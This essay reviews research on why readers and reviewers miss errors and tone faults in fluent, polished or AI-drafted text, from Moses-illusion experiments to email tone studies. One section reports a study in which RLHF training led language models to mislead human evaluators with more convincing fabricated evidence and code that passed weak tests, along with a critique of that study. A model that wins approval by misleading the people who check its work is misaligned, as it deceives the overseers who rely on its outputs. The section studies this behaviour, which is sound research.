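People's confidence gives a clearer sign that something registers even when they miss an error. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) had 100 people answer each of 20 trivia questions twice, first within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, then with unlimited time. They got 20% of the distorted questions right at first and 36% after reflection. Nearly half of the correct final answers had been correct from the start, so spotting an anomaly does not always take slow thought. When people missed the distortion in the hurried round, their confidence averaged 72%, compared with 90% for correct answers to sound questions. Some of them may not have known the answer, but confidence across right and wrong answers to the sound questions averaged about 85%, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Such a faint doubt may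 not be enough to make a reviewer stop.

People's purpose in reading makes a larger difference. Bohan gave 60 students a booklet of news stories, each followed by a question, and put anomalies in some of the questions. The students' main job was to answer the questions, but Bohan had also asked them to circle any anomaly they noticed. They noticed 10%. When they went through the items again only to find anomalies, they found another 25.5%. Some of that gain must come from reading the text twice, and almost two-thirds of the anomalies still went unnoticed. A manager who reads a draft to make a decision about the budget is like the students answering questions. One who reads it to find faults will do better, but could still miss a lot.

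Emphasizing the anomalous word also helps readers notice it. In a related experiment that Bohan describes, printing that word in bold raised detection during question-answering from 27% to 36%. Bold type on an unrelated word had no effect.

### Does difficult type make readers more careful?

None of this yet shows that ease of reading makes people miss errors. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz, 2008) is the most direct test. Song and Schwarz argue that because familiar things are easy to process, people infer familiarity from ease, even when the ease comes from something irrelevant, like clear print. They therefore predict that people will trust the first answer that comes to mind if a question feels familiar, and look again if it feels strange.

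Song and Schwarz printed the same questions in either an easy font (black Arial) or a hard one (a grey script). In the first experiment, 32 students answered an ordinary trivia question and then the Moses question, which asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark (it was Noah who took them). The students knew to write "can't say" if a question had no correct answer when taken literally. For the Moses question, 1 of 17 did so with the easy font and 6 of 15 with the hard one. The second experiment, with 60 students, asked instead what swallowed Joshua (it was Jonah who was swallowed). This time 7 of 30 students caught the error with the easy font and 12 of 30 with the hard one, a difference that is not statistically significant by itself. Across both experiments, 8 of 47 students caught the error with the easy font and 18 of 45 with the hard one, which is a statistically significant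 difference.

| | Easy font | Hard font |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted question: "can't say" (correct) | 8 of 47 (17%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |
| Distorted question: tempting answer | 29 of 47 (62%) | 15 of 45 (33%) |
| Sound question: "Switzerland" (correct) | 34 of 47 (72%) | 23 of 45 (51%) |
| Sound question: "can't say" | 0 of 47 | 0 of 45 |

The hard font helped people with the distorted question but hurt them with the undistorted one, to which more of them answered "don't know". Song and Schwarz use this to rule out the simplest explanation, that a difficult font makes people pay more attention, because more attention should not make people less likely to recall the answer "Switzerland". They conclude that difficulty makes people rely less on their first association, whether or not it is right.

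The hit rate in the table more than doubled and the false-alarm rate stayed at zero, but when false alarms are this rare, a small experiment can't distinguish higher sensitivity from a lower criterion. Suppose a reader has a d′ of 2 whatever the font. If she requires so much evidence that she reports only 17% of distorted questions, signal detection theory predicts that she will wrongly report about 0.2% of sound ones. If she lowers her criterion until she reports 40%, that figure rises to about 1%. With some 45 people answering one sound question each, either rate can easily produce no false alarms. Speckmann and Unkelbach recount that an earlier set of Moses experiments by Kamas, Reder and Ayers found such a shift in criterion, with people becoming readier to answer "can't say" to both distorted and sound questions.

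The best description is probably that people became more hesitant, which helps when the obvious answer is wrong. General disruption does not explain everything either, because someone who was merely confused would have no reason to write "can't say" for Moses and never for Switzerland. Hesitation can also affect choices that have no wrong answer. *If it's easy to read, it's easy to do* (Song and Schwarz, 2023) describes an experiment by Novemsky and colleagues in which people were more inclined to put off choosing between options when the font was hard to read. Reviewers who reacted this way would catch more errors but also hold up more sound messages.

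The experiments are small, with one distorted question per person, and later research on the wider idea is discouraging. Song and Schwarz pointed to early work by Adam Alter and colleagues suggesting that difficulty makes people reason more analytically. The most famous demonstration gave 40 people problems with an appealing wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, though most people think of ten. People who read the problems in a hard-to-read font solved more of them. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no benefit under any conditions. Across more than 7,000 people, the average score was 1.43 out of 3 with easy fonts and 1.42 with hard ones, according to The Learning Scientists'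 *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016). The hard fonts also slowed people down slightly.

*Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2021) extended the negative result beyond arithmetic. These negative results do not directly refute the Moses result, because solving a puzzle differs from noticing a wrong name. But they remove most of the support for the general mechanism behind it, so the evidence that a hard-to-read font helps people notice semantic errors comes largely from 92 students.

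### Typos and tangled sentences

Obvious errors may not make readers more alert to errors of meaning. *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions* (Hsu and Kaiser, 2025) reports three studies of whether rough prose makes readers more careful, as it should if smooth prose makes them less so. The studies added a second error to sentences like the Moses question, such as a missing word or a typo, which interrupts reading and shows that the writer made a mistake. The second error seemed to distract people from the semantic one, and there was no clear evidence that noticing it made them read more deeply. Hsu and Kaiser suggest that shallow processing may simply be the default.

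If fluent text lowers scrutiny, as the second premise holds, a reviewer should examine a draft more closely after finding a typo in it. Hsu and Kaiser's account suggests otherwise. A manager who stops to correct "recieve" has used attention on spelling and may be less likely to wonder about "some of the tables". AI text would then help reviewers slightly, because it leaves them nothing trivial to correct. The evidence is preliminary, since Hsu and Kaiser published it as a conference abstract without figures. The effect of a single typo may also differ from that of a page of awkward writing.

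However, awkward writing can also make errors harder to notice. In the booklet experiment, Bohan varied how complicated the sentence was before the wrong word. In the simpler version, the officials "must negotiate the demands of the hostages" straight away, while the other version began with a clause about ensuring the passengers' safety. Students eventually caught 40% of the anomalies in the simpler sentences and 31% in the more complicated ones. Bohan attributes this to the extra material using up working memory that readers needed for checking meaning. An eye-tracking version of the experiment found a smaller difference, 34% against 30%, which was not reliable, so the effect is probably modest.

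Still, it runs in the opposite direction from the font result. Difficulty may make a reader suspect an error, but it also uses up the mental capacity needed to find it. A tangled sentence gives the reader a lot more to remember, while a blurred typeface adds little. Deliberately clumsy drafts could therefore lead reviewers to miss more errors, including the ones the clumsiness was supposed to expose.

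### From a wrong word to a misleading one

The reply to the bereaved employee contains no error as plain as Moses, but its opening, "Thank you for reaching out", might get past a reviewer for a similar reason. The phrase fits a reply to a message, so a reader who checks only for general fit has no reason to examine it. This is an inference from the theory, since the anomaly experiments did not measure tone. General knowledge is also not enough for the manager to see the fault here. He has to keep the employee and her situation in mind while he reads.

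To notice the problem with "Some of the tables have been corrected", the manager has to compare the implied "not all" with what he knows, which is closer to what psychologists have studied. Bott and Noveck (2004), in *Some Utterances Are Underinformative*, gave people almost the same task with sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals", which is literally true but false if "some" means "not all". People who took "some" to mean "not all" needed more time. When people had less than a second to respond, 72% of answers were "true", compared with 56% when they had three seconds. De Neys and Schaeken (2007), in *When People Are More Logical Under Cognitive Load*, had people judge such sentences while remembering a pattern of dots, much like the memory task that Beucler and colleagues later used. Under this load, people accepted the literal meaning more often.

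This suggests that a hurried reviewer may read "some" literally, find the sentence true and approve it. The recipient, who has more time, may then take "some" to imply "not all".

Later work has challenged the idea that implicatures always take extra effort. Grodner and colleagues (2010) tracked people's eyes as they listened to instructions about pictures, and found that they could interpret "some" as "not all" as quickly as they understood "all". Van Tiel, Pankratz and Sun (2019) compared several scalar words and found that some took extra effort but others didn't. Many researchers now think that the speed of an inference depends on how strongly the context supports it and which alternatives the listener has in mind. So reviewers under time pressure won't miss every implicature. They are most likely to miss one that they, like the manager with his finished tables, have no particular reason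 to draw.

These experiments are also limited as evidence that readers miss errors, because a person who answers "true" to "Some elephants are mammals" may have noticed the problem and accepted the sentence anyway, which is called pragmatic tolerance. Yes-or-no answers do not separate tolerance from a failure to notice, but graded ratings do so better. The experiments also do not cover omissions, such as the missing regional office in the agent's report.

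Font experiments don't change the wording, so they also can't measure how much easier an AI draft is to read than a colleague's own prose. Song and Schwarz's pretest readers rated the Arial sentence 6.8 out of 7 for ease and the grey script 4.2. The gap between an AI draft and a competent human one could be much smaller. An experiment on AI-polished drafts is closer to the real case because it varies the wording, although polish also affects what readers think of the writer. Even if the font effect is real, it would be hard to use in practice. Song and Schwarz expect it to fade once readers realise that the difficulty comes from the typeface, and reviewers who received every draft in grey script would soon realise this.

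## What polish and a confident manner tell a reviewer

Polish could make a reviewer less careful even when the text is hard to read. A reviewer who takes polish as a sign of care will assume that the author has already checked for problems, so he has less reason to look for more. The manager in the opening example might assume his AI draft is finished and send it after a glance.

For a long time, it was sensible to read polish as a sign of effort. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses research that people delegate to AI agents, argues that rough drafts used to give readers clues about the effort behind a study, and that polished writing at least suggested the author had spent time on the presentation. AI tools now produce polished writing without the author having to spend that time.

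If reviewers scrutinize polished text less because it is easy to read, they should miss more errors in text that they read quickly. If they do so because they infer from the polish that the text is finished, they should miss more errors in finished-looking text even when they read it slowly, and they should catch more once they learn that it is a first attempt.

### Two flaws in a proposal

The workplace software company Atlassian ran an experiment relevant to both predictions. Its researchers recruited 950 full-time knowledge workers and analysed 903 responses after removing suspicious ones. Each person reviewed one version of a proposal to build a self-help website that would reduce support requests to an IT department. The researchers had planted two flaws. The proposal had no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by the site's traffic, although the aim was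 to reduce requests.

One group saw an unpolished version. Another saw a version with AI polish, which Atlassian defines as corrected grammar, added formatting and business language in place of plain words. The last group saw a polished version with the line "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback.

Compared with people who read the rough version, reviewers of the unlabelled polished version were 22% less likely to flag the missing plan, 15% less likely to flag the wrong measure of success, and 18% less willing to give feedback. They were also 1.7 times as likely to agree that the author had put in a lot of effort, and 2.5 times as likely to rate the draft as highly finalized.

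Reviewers spent 62% more time on the polished version and read it 31% more slowly. (The slower speed alone would add only about 45% to the time, so the polished draft was probably about 12% longer as well.) They missed more errors in it despite working harder, which fits the inference better than ease of reading. If ease were the cause, slower reading should have come with more caution and fewer misses.

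Another possible explanation is that business language used up the attention reviewers needed for the plan itself, as complicated sentences seem to have done in Bohan's experiments. The label's effect counts against this, because the label changed reviewers' responses without making the prose simpler. With the label, the share of reviewers who thought the draft highly finalized fell from 37% to 21%, and reviewers were as willing to criticise it as they were the rough version. They did not think less of the author, and 69% credited the author with high effort, compared with 64% without the label.

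Atlassian concludes that the label almost entirely removes the effect of polish. That may be right, but the label came with a request for feedback, and people may criticise more just because they are asked. The company also gives no figures for how many flaws reviewers found in the labelled version. Nor did anyone review a sound proposal, so the experiment can't separate reviewers' ability to tell flawed proposals from sound ones from their willingness to criticise. Reviewers of the polished version were less willing to give feedback, which suggests that some held back criticism they could have made.

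Managers and people over 45 found about as many flaws in polished work as in unpolished work, but entry-level employees and people under 30 found far fewer when the work was polished. Atlassian attributes the difference to experience. Managers may also be more used to criticising other people's plans, and freer to do so.

All of this comes from a company's own undated report about a single document. A language model coded the written answers, and the report gives relative changes without the underlying rates, so a 22% drop could mean a fall from 50% to 39% or from 10% to about 8%. Both flaws concern planning, and the experiment did not test tone. The missing plan resembles one pragmatic error, the agent's report that left out the northern office, because nothing on the page looks wrong in either case. But anyone who has worked in an office can work out that a website needs visitors, whereas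 only someone who remembers the assignment would notice that the northern office is missing.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), in which "fluency" means skill in using AI, found a similar pattern in everyday use. The company analysed 9,830 conversations with its model Claude from one week in January 2026. In the 1,209 conversations where Claude produced something such as a document, an app or code, users gave more direction than in the rest and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning.

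Anthropic suggests that "if the work looks finished, users might treat it as such". Its other explanations are that accuracy may matter less in tasks like designing a web page and that people may test what they receive outside the conversation. The drop in comments about missing context is the most relevant figure here, because pragmatic errors depend on context, but the drop is small and the kinds of conversation being compared differ in many other ways.

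### Confident wording

People also tend to assume that someone who writes confidently knows the subject. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using crowdworkers because developers rely on such workers' ratings to evaluate and train language models.

The researchers had several models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to make some of the texts more assertive or more cautious, and others more complex or simpler. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the resulting 1,500 outputs, another rated their overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex they were. The researchers also labelled 300 of them themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

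Crowdworkers reported too few factual errors and too few inconsistencies, meaning places where an answer misrepresented material in the request. The shortfall was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. But crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without any special instruction, even though the researchers found fewer. Hesitant wording seems to have made crowdworkers suspicious whether or not there were errors, which looks more like a greater readiness to report errors than a better ability to detect them.

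More assertive answers also tended to get higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. The correlation between complexity and rated quality was 0.53. The influence could run either way, because people may also perceive a good answer as more assertive.

Another result suggests that a general impression can affect specific judgements. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues paired some requests with answers to a different request. Crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more of them as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although a mismatch with the request causes neither problem. If a bad first impression led to these ratings, a good one could plausibly lead reviewers to overlook real errors.

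Hosking and colleagues based their ten error types partly on Grice's maxims, taking the maxim of Quantity, for example, to rule out repetition. But they dropped criteria they considered too subjective, such as ease of understanding, and no category covered false implicatures, unsuitable tone or a misjudged relationship. The two categories closest to pragmatics were repetition and irrelevance, which breaks the maxim of Relation. Crowdworkers wrongly saw assertive and complex answers as less repetitive, but assertiveness had no significant effect on how often they reported irrelevance. So the experiment shows that a confident manner can hide factual errors, but leaves open whether it can also hide pragmatic ones.

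*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) summarises a study by Wu and Aji in which human evaluators rewarded polished answers despite factual mistakes. AI judges did the same. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most AI judges favoured formatted text more than human readers did.

Confidence probably works best on readers who can't check the claim. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compares advice that people and language models gave to quiz-takers. The human advisers used hedging words about 40% more often than the models. The paper suggests that quiz-takers trust a confident, emphatic style more, but that it may backfire when they know the answer is wrong.

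AI editing can add this confidence to text that lacked it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five language models paraphrase or rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. In one example, a radiologist had listed chronic lung disease among the possible explanations for a feature on an X-ray, and the model's paraphrase attributed the feature to the disease. Depending on the model and task, 12.5% to 75.3% of outputs expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Most of the models were one and a half to two times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. The changes could also build up with repeated paraphrasing. One Claude model raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

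Another language model made these comparisons. Belem and colleagues checked it against 129 people and found that it matched the average human judgement better than a typical individual did. The people agreed only weakly with one another, scoring about 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A reviewer might therefore miss that an edit has made a sentence more certain, even with both versions on screen.

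An office worker who writes "the tables may be ready by Friday" and gets back "the tables will be ready by Friday" has made a promise she did not intend. Belem and colleagues did not test whether reviewers catch such changes. But if Hosking and colleagues' result applies here, the edit introduces an error and also makes the text sound more confident, so people are less likely to object.

### When a model learns to win approval

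Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers then train the first model to get high predicted ratings. If the raters trust persuasive writing, this training might improve the model's persuasiveness more than its accuracy.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect by having people evaluate a model's output from before and after such training. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. They could consult the passage and the model's argument for its answer. In the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The researchers paid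 more for correct decisions.

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it greatly increased how often people approved wrong output (a "miss" in signal detection terms).

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
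| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Leniency alone doesn't seem to explain this. In the first reading condition, approvals of all answers, right and wrong, rose by only 6 points, so people had probably also begun to reject more of the correct ones. They misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance.

The reviewers didn't put in less effort, either. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, averaging 558 seconds compared with 540. Those programs also had more tangled logic and were harder to read, so ease of reading can't explain why the programmers approved them. Because they had trouble following the code, the programmers relied on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. In the reading task, the trained model's arguments were more consistent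 and its made-up evidence was more believable. Misleading arguments and code like these go well beyond polish.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the code and found major bugs in the training. In the reading task, the reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding plausible. The model being trained was given such a short extract that about 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it, so it had little chance of learning to be right and could mainly learn to be persuasive.

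Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems for the general reward model and also switched to a newer language model and changed the prompts. Training then made the answers much more accurate, and they found no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, to imitate human judges who don't have time to check a long text.

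The critique removes most of the support for the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It weakens the findings about readers less, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations. In the experiment, people approved more wrong answers when the arguments for them were more convincing, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the set-up gave the model unusually strong incentives to persuade. Both tasks concerned correctness, so they provide little evidence about tone.

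### Fluent translations that are wrong

Good prose and faithful content are easier to separate in machine translation, where researchers call a translation fluent if it reads well in the new language and adequate if it keeps the meaning of the original. A fluent but inadequate translation can do harm. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) recounts how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 because Facebook had mistranslated "good morning" in his post as "attack them".

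In a pilot study, 89 people each read five machine translations of news passages and rated their trust in the system. Everyone saw the same translations except for the fourth, which was good for one group, clumsy for another, and fluent but misleading for the rest. After each machine translation, participants also saw a human one.

The clumsy translation reduced average trust from 3.50 to 2.31. The misleading one reduced it by only 0.21, and this change did not differ significantly from the change in the group that saw a good translation. Even seeing the human version did not clearly change how people rated the misleading passage, which scored 3.00 before and 3.11 after.

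This looks like a strong preference for fluency over accuracy, but the study used only one example of each kind. Martindale and Carpuat also did not check whether participants understood from the human version that the machine had misled them, and some may have skimmed it. Trust in a system is also different from the ability to find an error in a text.

A larger study supports a different explanation. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. Visitors read her Spanish messages next to English translations and chose which of two pictures showed where she had been. In one message, she wrote that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the English translation was "Write letters and signs", which led people towards a picture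 of a wall of sticky notes rather than the correct picture of a floor.

Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed errors of meaning, as we would expect if fluent text hides errors. But visitors with no Spanish noticed neither, even though native English speakers had identified the clumsy sentences from the English alone when the researchers prepared the materials. If fluency had been the main thing misleading these visitors, the clumsy English should have made them suspicious.

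In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that people mistake plausible language for truth because they are primed to trust fluency. Xiao and colleagues conclude that their visitors relied on bad translations mainly because they had no way to check them, not because they felt sure the translations were right. People who knew less Spanish were less confident, and confidence did not vary reliably with the type of error.

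In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether translations of Covid-19 guidance were safe to pass on to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Participants were better at recognising good translations than bad ones. Their decisions improved when they could see the Spanish translated back into English, and improved most with a table comparing answers to specific questions based on the original with answers based on the translation. Highlighting suspected errors in the Spanish made no significant difference. A reviewer who can't tell how a message will come across may likewise gain more from something to compare it with than from a warning that fluent prose can mislead.

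### Readers who distrust polish

Polish can also make reviewers more critical. Once people associate a smooth professional manner with AI, a phrase like "Thank you for reaching out" may put them on guard. They might then catch more tonal errors in AI text than in a colleague's clumsy email.

People judge AI users harshly. In an experiment reported in Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, nearly 1,000 knowledge workers rated a hypothetical colleague who admitted to using AI as far lazier than one who did not. They were also 24 percentage points less likely to recommend that colleague for a prominent project, although the work was identical. But they were judging the person, and people can think less of an author without reading the text closely. If suspicion made reviewers object to sound and faulty messages alike, it would lower their criterion for objecting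 without improving their sensitivity to faults.

Scientific publishing offers some evidence that expert readers can see past polished writing. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compares manuscripts from three online repositories. Papers with more complex language were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed venue if they were written without AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The paper concludes that complex AI language often hides weak science. The lower publication rate suggests that it didn't fully hide those weaknesses from peer reviewers. Publication depends on many other things, including where authors submit, and these reviewers were assessing science and had more time than someone clearing an inbox. Still, the result fits Atlassian's finding that polish barely affected managers.

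Suspicion helps a reviewer judge tone only if the wording still conveys that tone. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) examines what happens when people ask a model to "polish this before I send it". One comment, "some drunk moron will start another one soon", became "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". A program trained to detect hostility scored this comment and a second one at 0.33 and 0.93 before polishing, and at 0.04 and 0.01 afterwards, so a moderator could no longer tell which writer was the hostile one. The study used trained programs and a language model as readers and did not test human reviewers, but a suspicious person would also have little to find if the cues were gone from the text.

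The people reviewing AI prose may also not be the ones most likely to distrust it. The manager who reviews the draft asked for it and wants to get it sent. The employee who receives it may read every line more coldly than he did if she suspects that a machine wrote his condolences.

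## The recipient's reading, and why a reviewer may not share it

If the manager thinks his reply is friendly and the employee thinks it is cold, who is right depends on whose judgement counts, and there are at least four candidates.

### Four standards for a wrong tone

Judged by the sender's intention, a tone is wrong if it conveys an attitude the sender did not intend. Judged by the recipient's actual reading, it is wrong if she takes it badly. Under a community norm, it is wrong if most competent members of a group would find it unsuitable, whatever this recipient thinks. Under an expert standard, someone with relevant training decides, as the two physicians did when they coded AI drafts to patients.

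A message can meet some of these standards and fail others. Pollmann and Roos (2025), in *I get u*, describe an email announcing that all staff would have to work at least two Sundays a month. The boss presumably meant only to announce a schedule, and the wording is ordinary for a business that opens on Sundays. An expert applying Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness might find a mild fault, because the boss demanded a lot from staff without giving a reason or apologizing. But one recipient took real offence, because she went to church every Sunday and her boss knew it.

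A sender checking his own draft can sensibly judge it by his intention, which only he knows, but he needs another standard too because people who mean well still hurt others. The recipient's reading is the best evidence of whether a particular message did harm, although some recipients take offence at almost anything.

A community norm suits templates and training data, where the same wording may reach thousands of people, but email has few settled norms. Axtell, Moser and McGoldrick (2019), in *Professional Status and Norm Violation in Email Collaboration*, place it between the formality of letters and the informality of texting, which leaves room for different expectations. Expert judgement is most useful for faults that recipients can't see. For example, a patient may find a reply kind and never learn that it left out the information she most needed.

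The reply to the bereaved employee fails by all four standards, which makes it a good teaching example and an untypically easy one.

### Hearing a tone that is not on the page

Senders often misjudge how their words will sound to someone else. Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005) showed this in five experiments in *Egocentrism over e-mail*. In the best known, 30 pairs of students worked with lists of statements, half sarcastic and half serious. One student in each pair conveyed the statements by email or voice recording, and the other judged which were sarcastic. Senders expected their partners to be right about 78% of the time in either medium. According to Vickers's summary for managers, partners who heard a recording were right 73% of the time, and those who read an email were right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

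Across the first three experiments, senders overestimated themselves more by email than by voice or face to face. Friends did no better than strangers.

Kruger and colleagues suspected that senders "hear" their intended tone as they type and forget that the reader can't. If so, changing what senders hear should change how confident they are, and the last two experiments tested this. In one, students read their statements aloud before emailing them, either in the tone they intended or in the opposite one, so some read a sarcastic line as if they meant it. Those who used the opposite tone were less overconfident. In the other, students emailed jokes by a professional humorist, and some first watched a video of him performing them. Senders generally overestimated how funny recipients would find the jokes, and watching the video made them more optimistic, although the recipients got only the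 text.

Both results point to egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective when judging someone else's. Vanity about one's writing would not explain why reading a line aloud in the wrong tone made a difference.

Isolated sarcastic remarks are an unusually hard test, however, and the students had little reason to take as much care as they might over a real email. Medical Xpress (2016) describes three later experiments by Riordan and Trichtinger that covered a wider range of feelings. In the first two, writers composed emails that conveyed the presence or absence of eight emotions. Writers and readers were again more confident than their accuracy justified. Writers also expected friends to understand them better than strangers would, but friends did not. These experiments didn't exactly repeat the earlier ones, but they support the earlier findings about overconfidence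 and friends.

Academy of Management's *You aren’t as good at writing emails as you think you are* presents management scholar Kris Byron's view that positive emails tend to come across as neutral and neutral ones as negative. Pollmann and Roos tested this with real messages. They asked people to choose a text message from a friend or an email from work or school, rate how positive it had seemed from 1 to 9, and invite the sender to rate how positive it was meant to be on the same scale.

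The average intended rating for 171 text messages was 7.39, and the average perceived rating was 7.25. For 61 emails, the averages were 6.92 and 7.07. Statistical tests ruled out an average difference between intended and perceived ratings of more than half a point in either direction, so there was no sign that recipients read messages too negatively.

Pollmann and Roos conclude that people interpret the tone of everyday messages correctly. Their averages support that, but the sender's and the recipient's ratings of the same message correlated at only 0.33 for texts and 0.38 for emails. The gap between the two ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for texts and 1.6 for emails, compared with about 2 points if the ratings had been unrelated. Recipients who read a message too warmly offset those who read one too coldly, so the averages give a manager little assurance about how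 a particular email will be read. The correlations would probably be higher in a more varied sample, since nearly all these messages were pleasant and it is hard to rank pleasant messages.

Only 61 of the 361 people who supplied an email also got a rating from its sender, and participants probably avoided sharing awkward exchanges. So the study provides good evidence that ordinary email does not constantly cause offence, but little evidence about difficult messages such as condolences.

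### Approving words you did not choose

A sender who approves an AI draft differs from the senders in these studies because a model chose the words, though he still knows what he wants to convey.

Because he didn't write the sentences, he has no memory of how they sounded in his head, and this may help him read them more as a stranger would. But the joke experiment suggests that this helps only to a limited extent, since those senders hadn't written the jokes either and still overestimated how funny the recipients would find them. A manager who feels sorry for his colleague may hear that feeling in "I am sorry for your loss", where she sees a stock phrase. Kruger and colleagues did not study people approving drafts, so it is uncertain which effect is stronger.

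He also loses the word choices he makes with her in mind, often without noticing, when he writes to her himself. Pollmann and Roos think such adjustments are why senders and recipients agreed on average. If a model with no information about her drafts the message, he has to supply that knowledge while checking it. It is easier to write "So sorry about your dad" to an old colleague than to notice that a draft doesn't contain it.

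A hired rater, who scores drafts for a company that develops or tests models, usually knows neither the sender's intention nor the sender's relationship with the recipient. A study by Sillars and Zorn (2021) predates AI drafting but gives an idea of how much this matters. According to The Conversation's *It’s all too easy to be offended by an innocent work email*, 276 working adults in Australia and New Zealand each provided an email that had conveyed or provoked negative emotion. Outside observers then read the emails without any explanation.

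On a seven-point scale of negativity, recipients averaged 5.09 and observers 4.50. Some gap was inevitable because the recipients had picked emails that upset them. The weak correlation between the two sets of ratings, only 0.37, is more revealing. The three observers agreed well with one another, but they relied heavily on open hostility, such as insults and accusations. A count of those features correlated at 0.71 with the observers' ratings but only 0.33 with the recipients'. Raters can therefore agree closely among themselves and still misjudge how a message will affect its recipient.

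In 45 cases, the recipient's rating was far more negative than the observers'. Most of those emails were commands or requests, and some were courteous, including one with the line "I hope you are feeling ok". In 27 of the 45 cases, the recipient ranked below the sender. People in that position may look harder for signs of disapproval, as the employee might when her manager writes. Pollmann and Roos found no such effect of rank in their friendlier sample, so the effect may appear mainly when a message is already unwelcome.

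The reply to the employee shows what an outside rater would miss. Suppose the rater sees only the draft.

| What the rater doesn't know | How the draft looks as a result | Fault that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Shared facts: all the tables are now correct | "Some of the tables have been corrected" is a useful update | The false hint that errors remain |
| Earlier messages: she has already written "I'm back Monday" | Asking for a return date is reasonable | The demand for something she has already given |
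| History: they have worked together for years | "Thank you for reaching out" is a standard courtesy | The stiffness towards a close colleague |
| Rank: the sender is her manager | "In writing" is a matter of record-keeping | The suggestion that he is building a file on her |

Culture also matters. The opening might be suitable in an office where old colleagues write to each other formally. A rater from a less formal country could wrongly object to it, much as some non-Iranians in the TaarofBench study took ritual insistence literally.

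Anyone can still see a few of the draft's problems, such as the way it gives a bereavement one short sentence and then moves straight to budget tables. But the rater would let through the two faults with the clearest consequences, the false hint and the needless demand.

Reading more carefully would not help. Suppose a rater sees many pairs of drafts with identical wording, where one draft in each pair suits its recipient and the other doesn't. If she has only the text, she can't tell them apart, so over time she will flag the faulty drafts as often as the sound ones. Her sensitivity, d′, is zero, however well the drafts are written. This is the strongest argument for the third premise, that reviewers lack the recipient's view.

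### When readers disagree

Reviewers would still disagree even if they all had the full context, because people differ in what they find cold, funny or presumptuous. Some of the errors that reviewers seem to miss are therefore differences of taste.

In the first experiment of *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), 641 people each rated up to five pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up. Some people consistently gave higher marks than others, and these differences explained 28.6% of the variation in overall ratings. Researchers can correct for them by comparing each rating with the rater's usual score. Differences between individual texts explained another 19.1%. The remaining variation, about half of the total, mixes chance with the reactions of particular people to particular texts. These raters were bystanders judging advice,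 and the proportions might differ among real recipients.

When people labeling text to train or test AI systems disagree, researchers have traditionally settled the matter by majority vote. Supporters of an approach called perspectivism object that this throws away information. They argue that if older and younger readers consistently disagree about whether a remark is ironic, that is a fact about the remark and its audience, so researchers should keep every label and some record of who gave it. Frenda and colleagues (2023) did this in *EPIC*, a collection of social-media exchanges in five national varieties of English, labeled by people in the five corresponding countries. Models trained on different groups' labels judged irony quite differently.

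Work on sarcasm also shows that results depend on whose judgment is used as the standard. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection is Just Around the Corner, of Course!*, trained models on several collections of text. In some, writers had labelled their own remarks as sarcastic or not, and in others, outside readers had done it. The models predicted the outside readers' labels better, probably because outside readers can judge only by the text, whereas writers also know what they meant.

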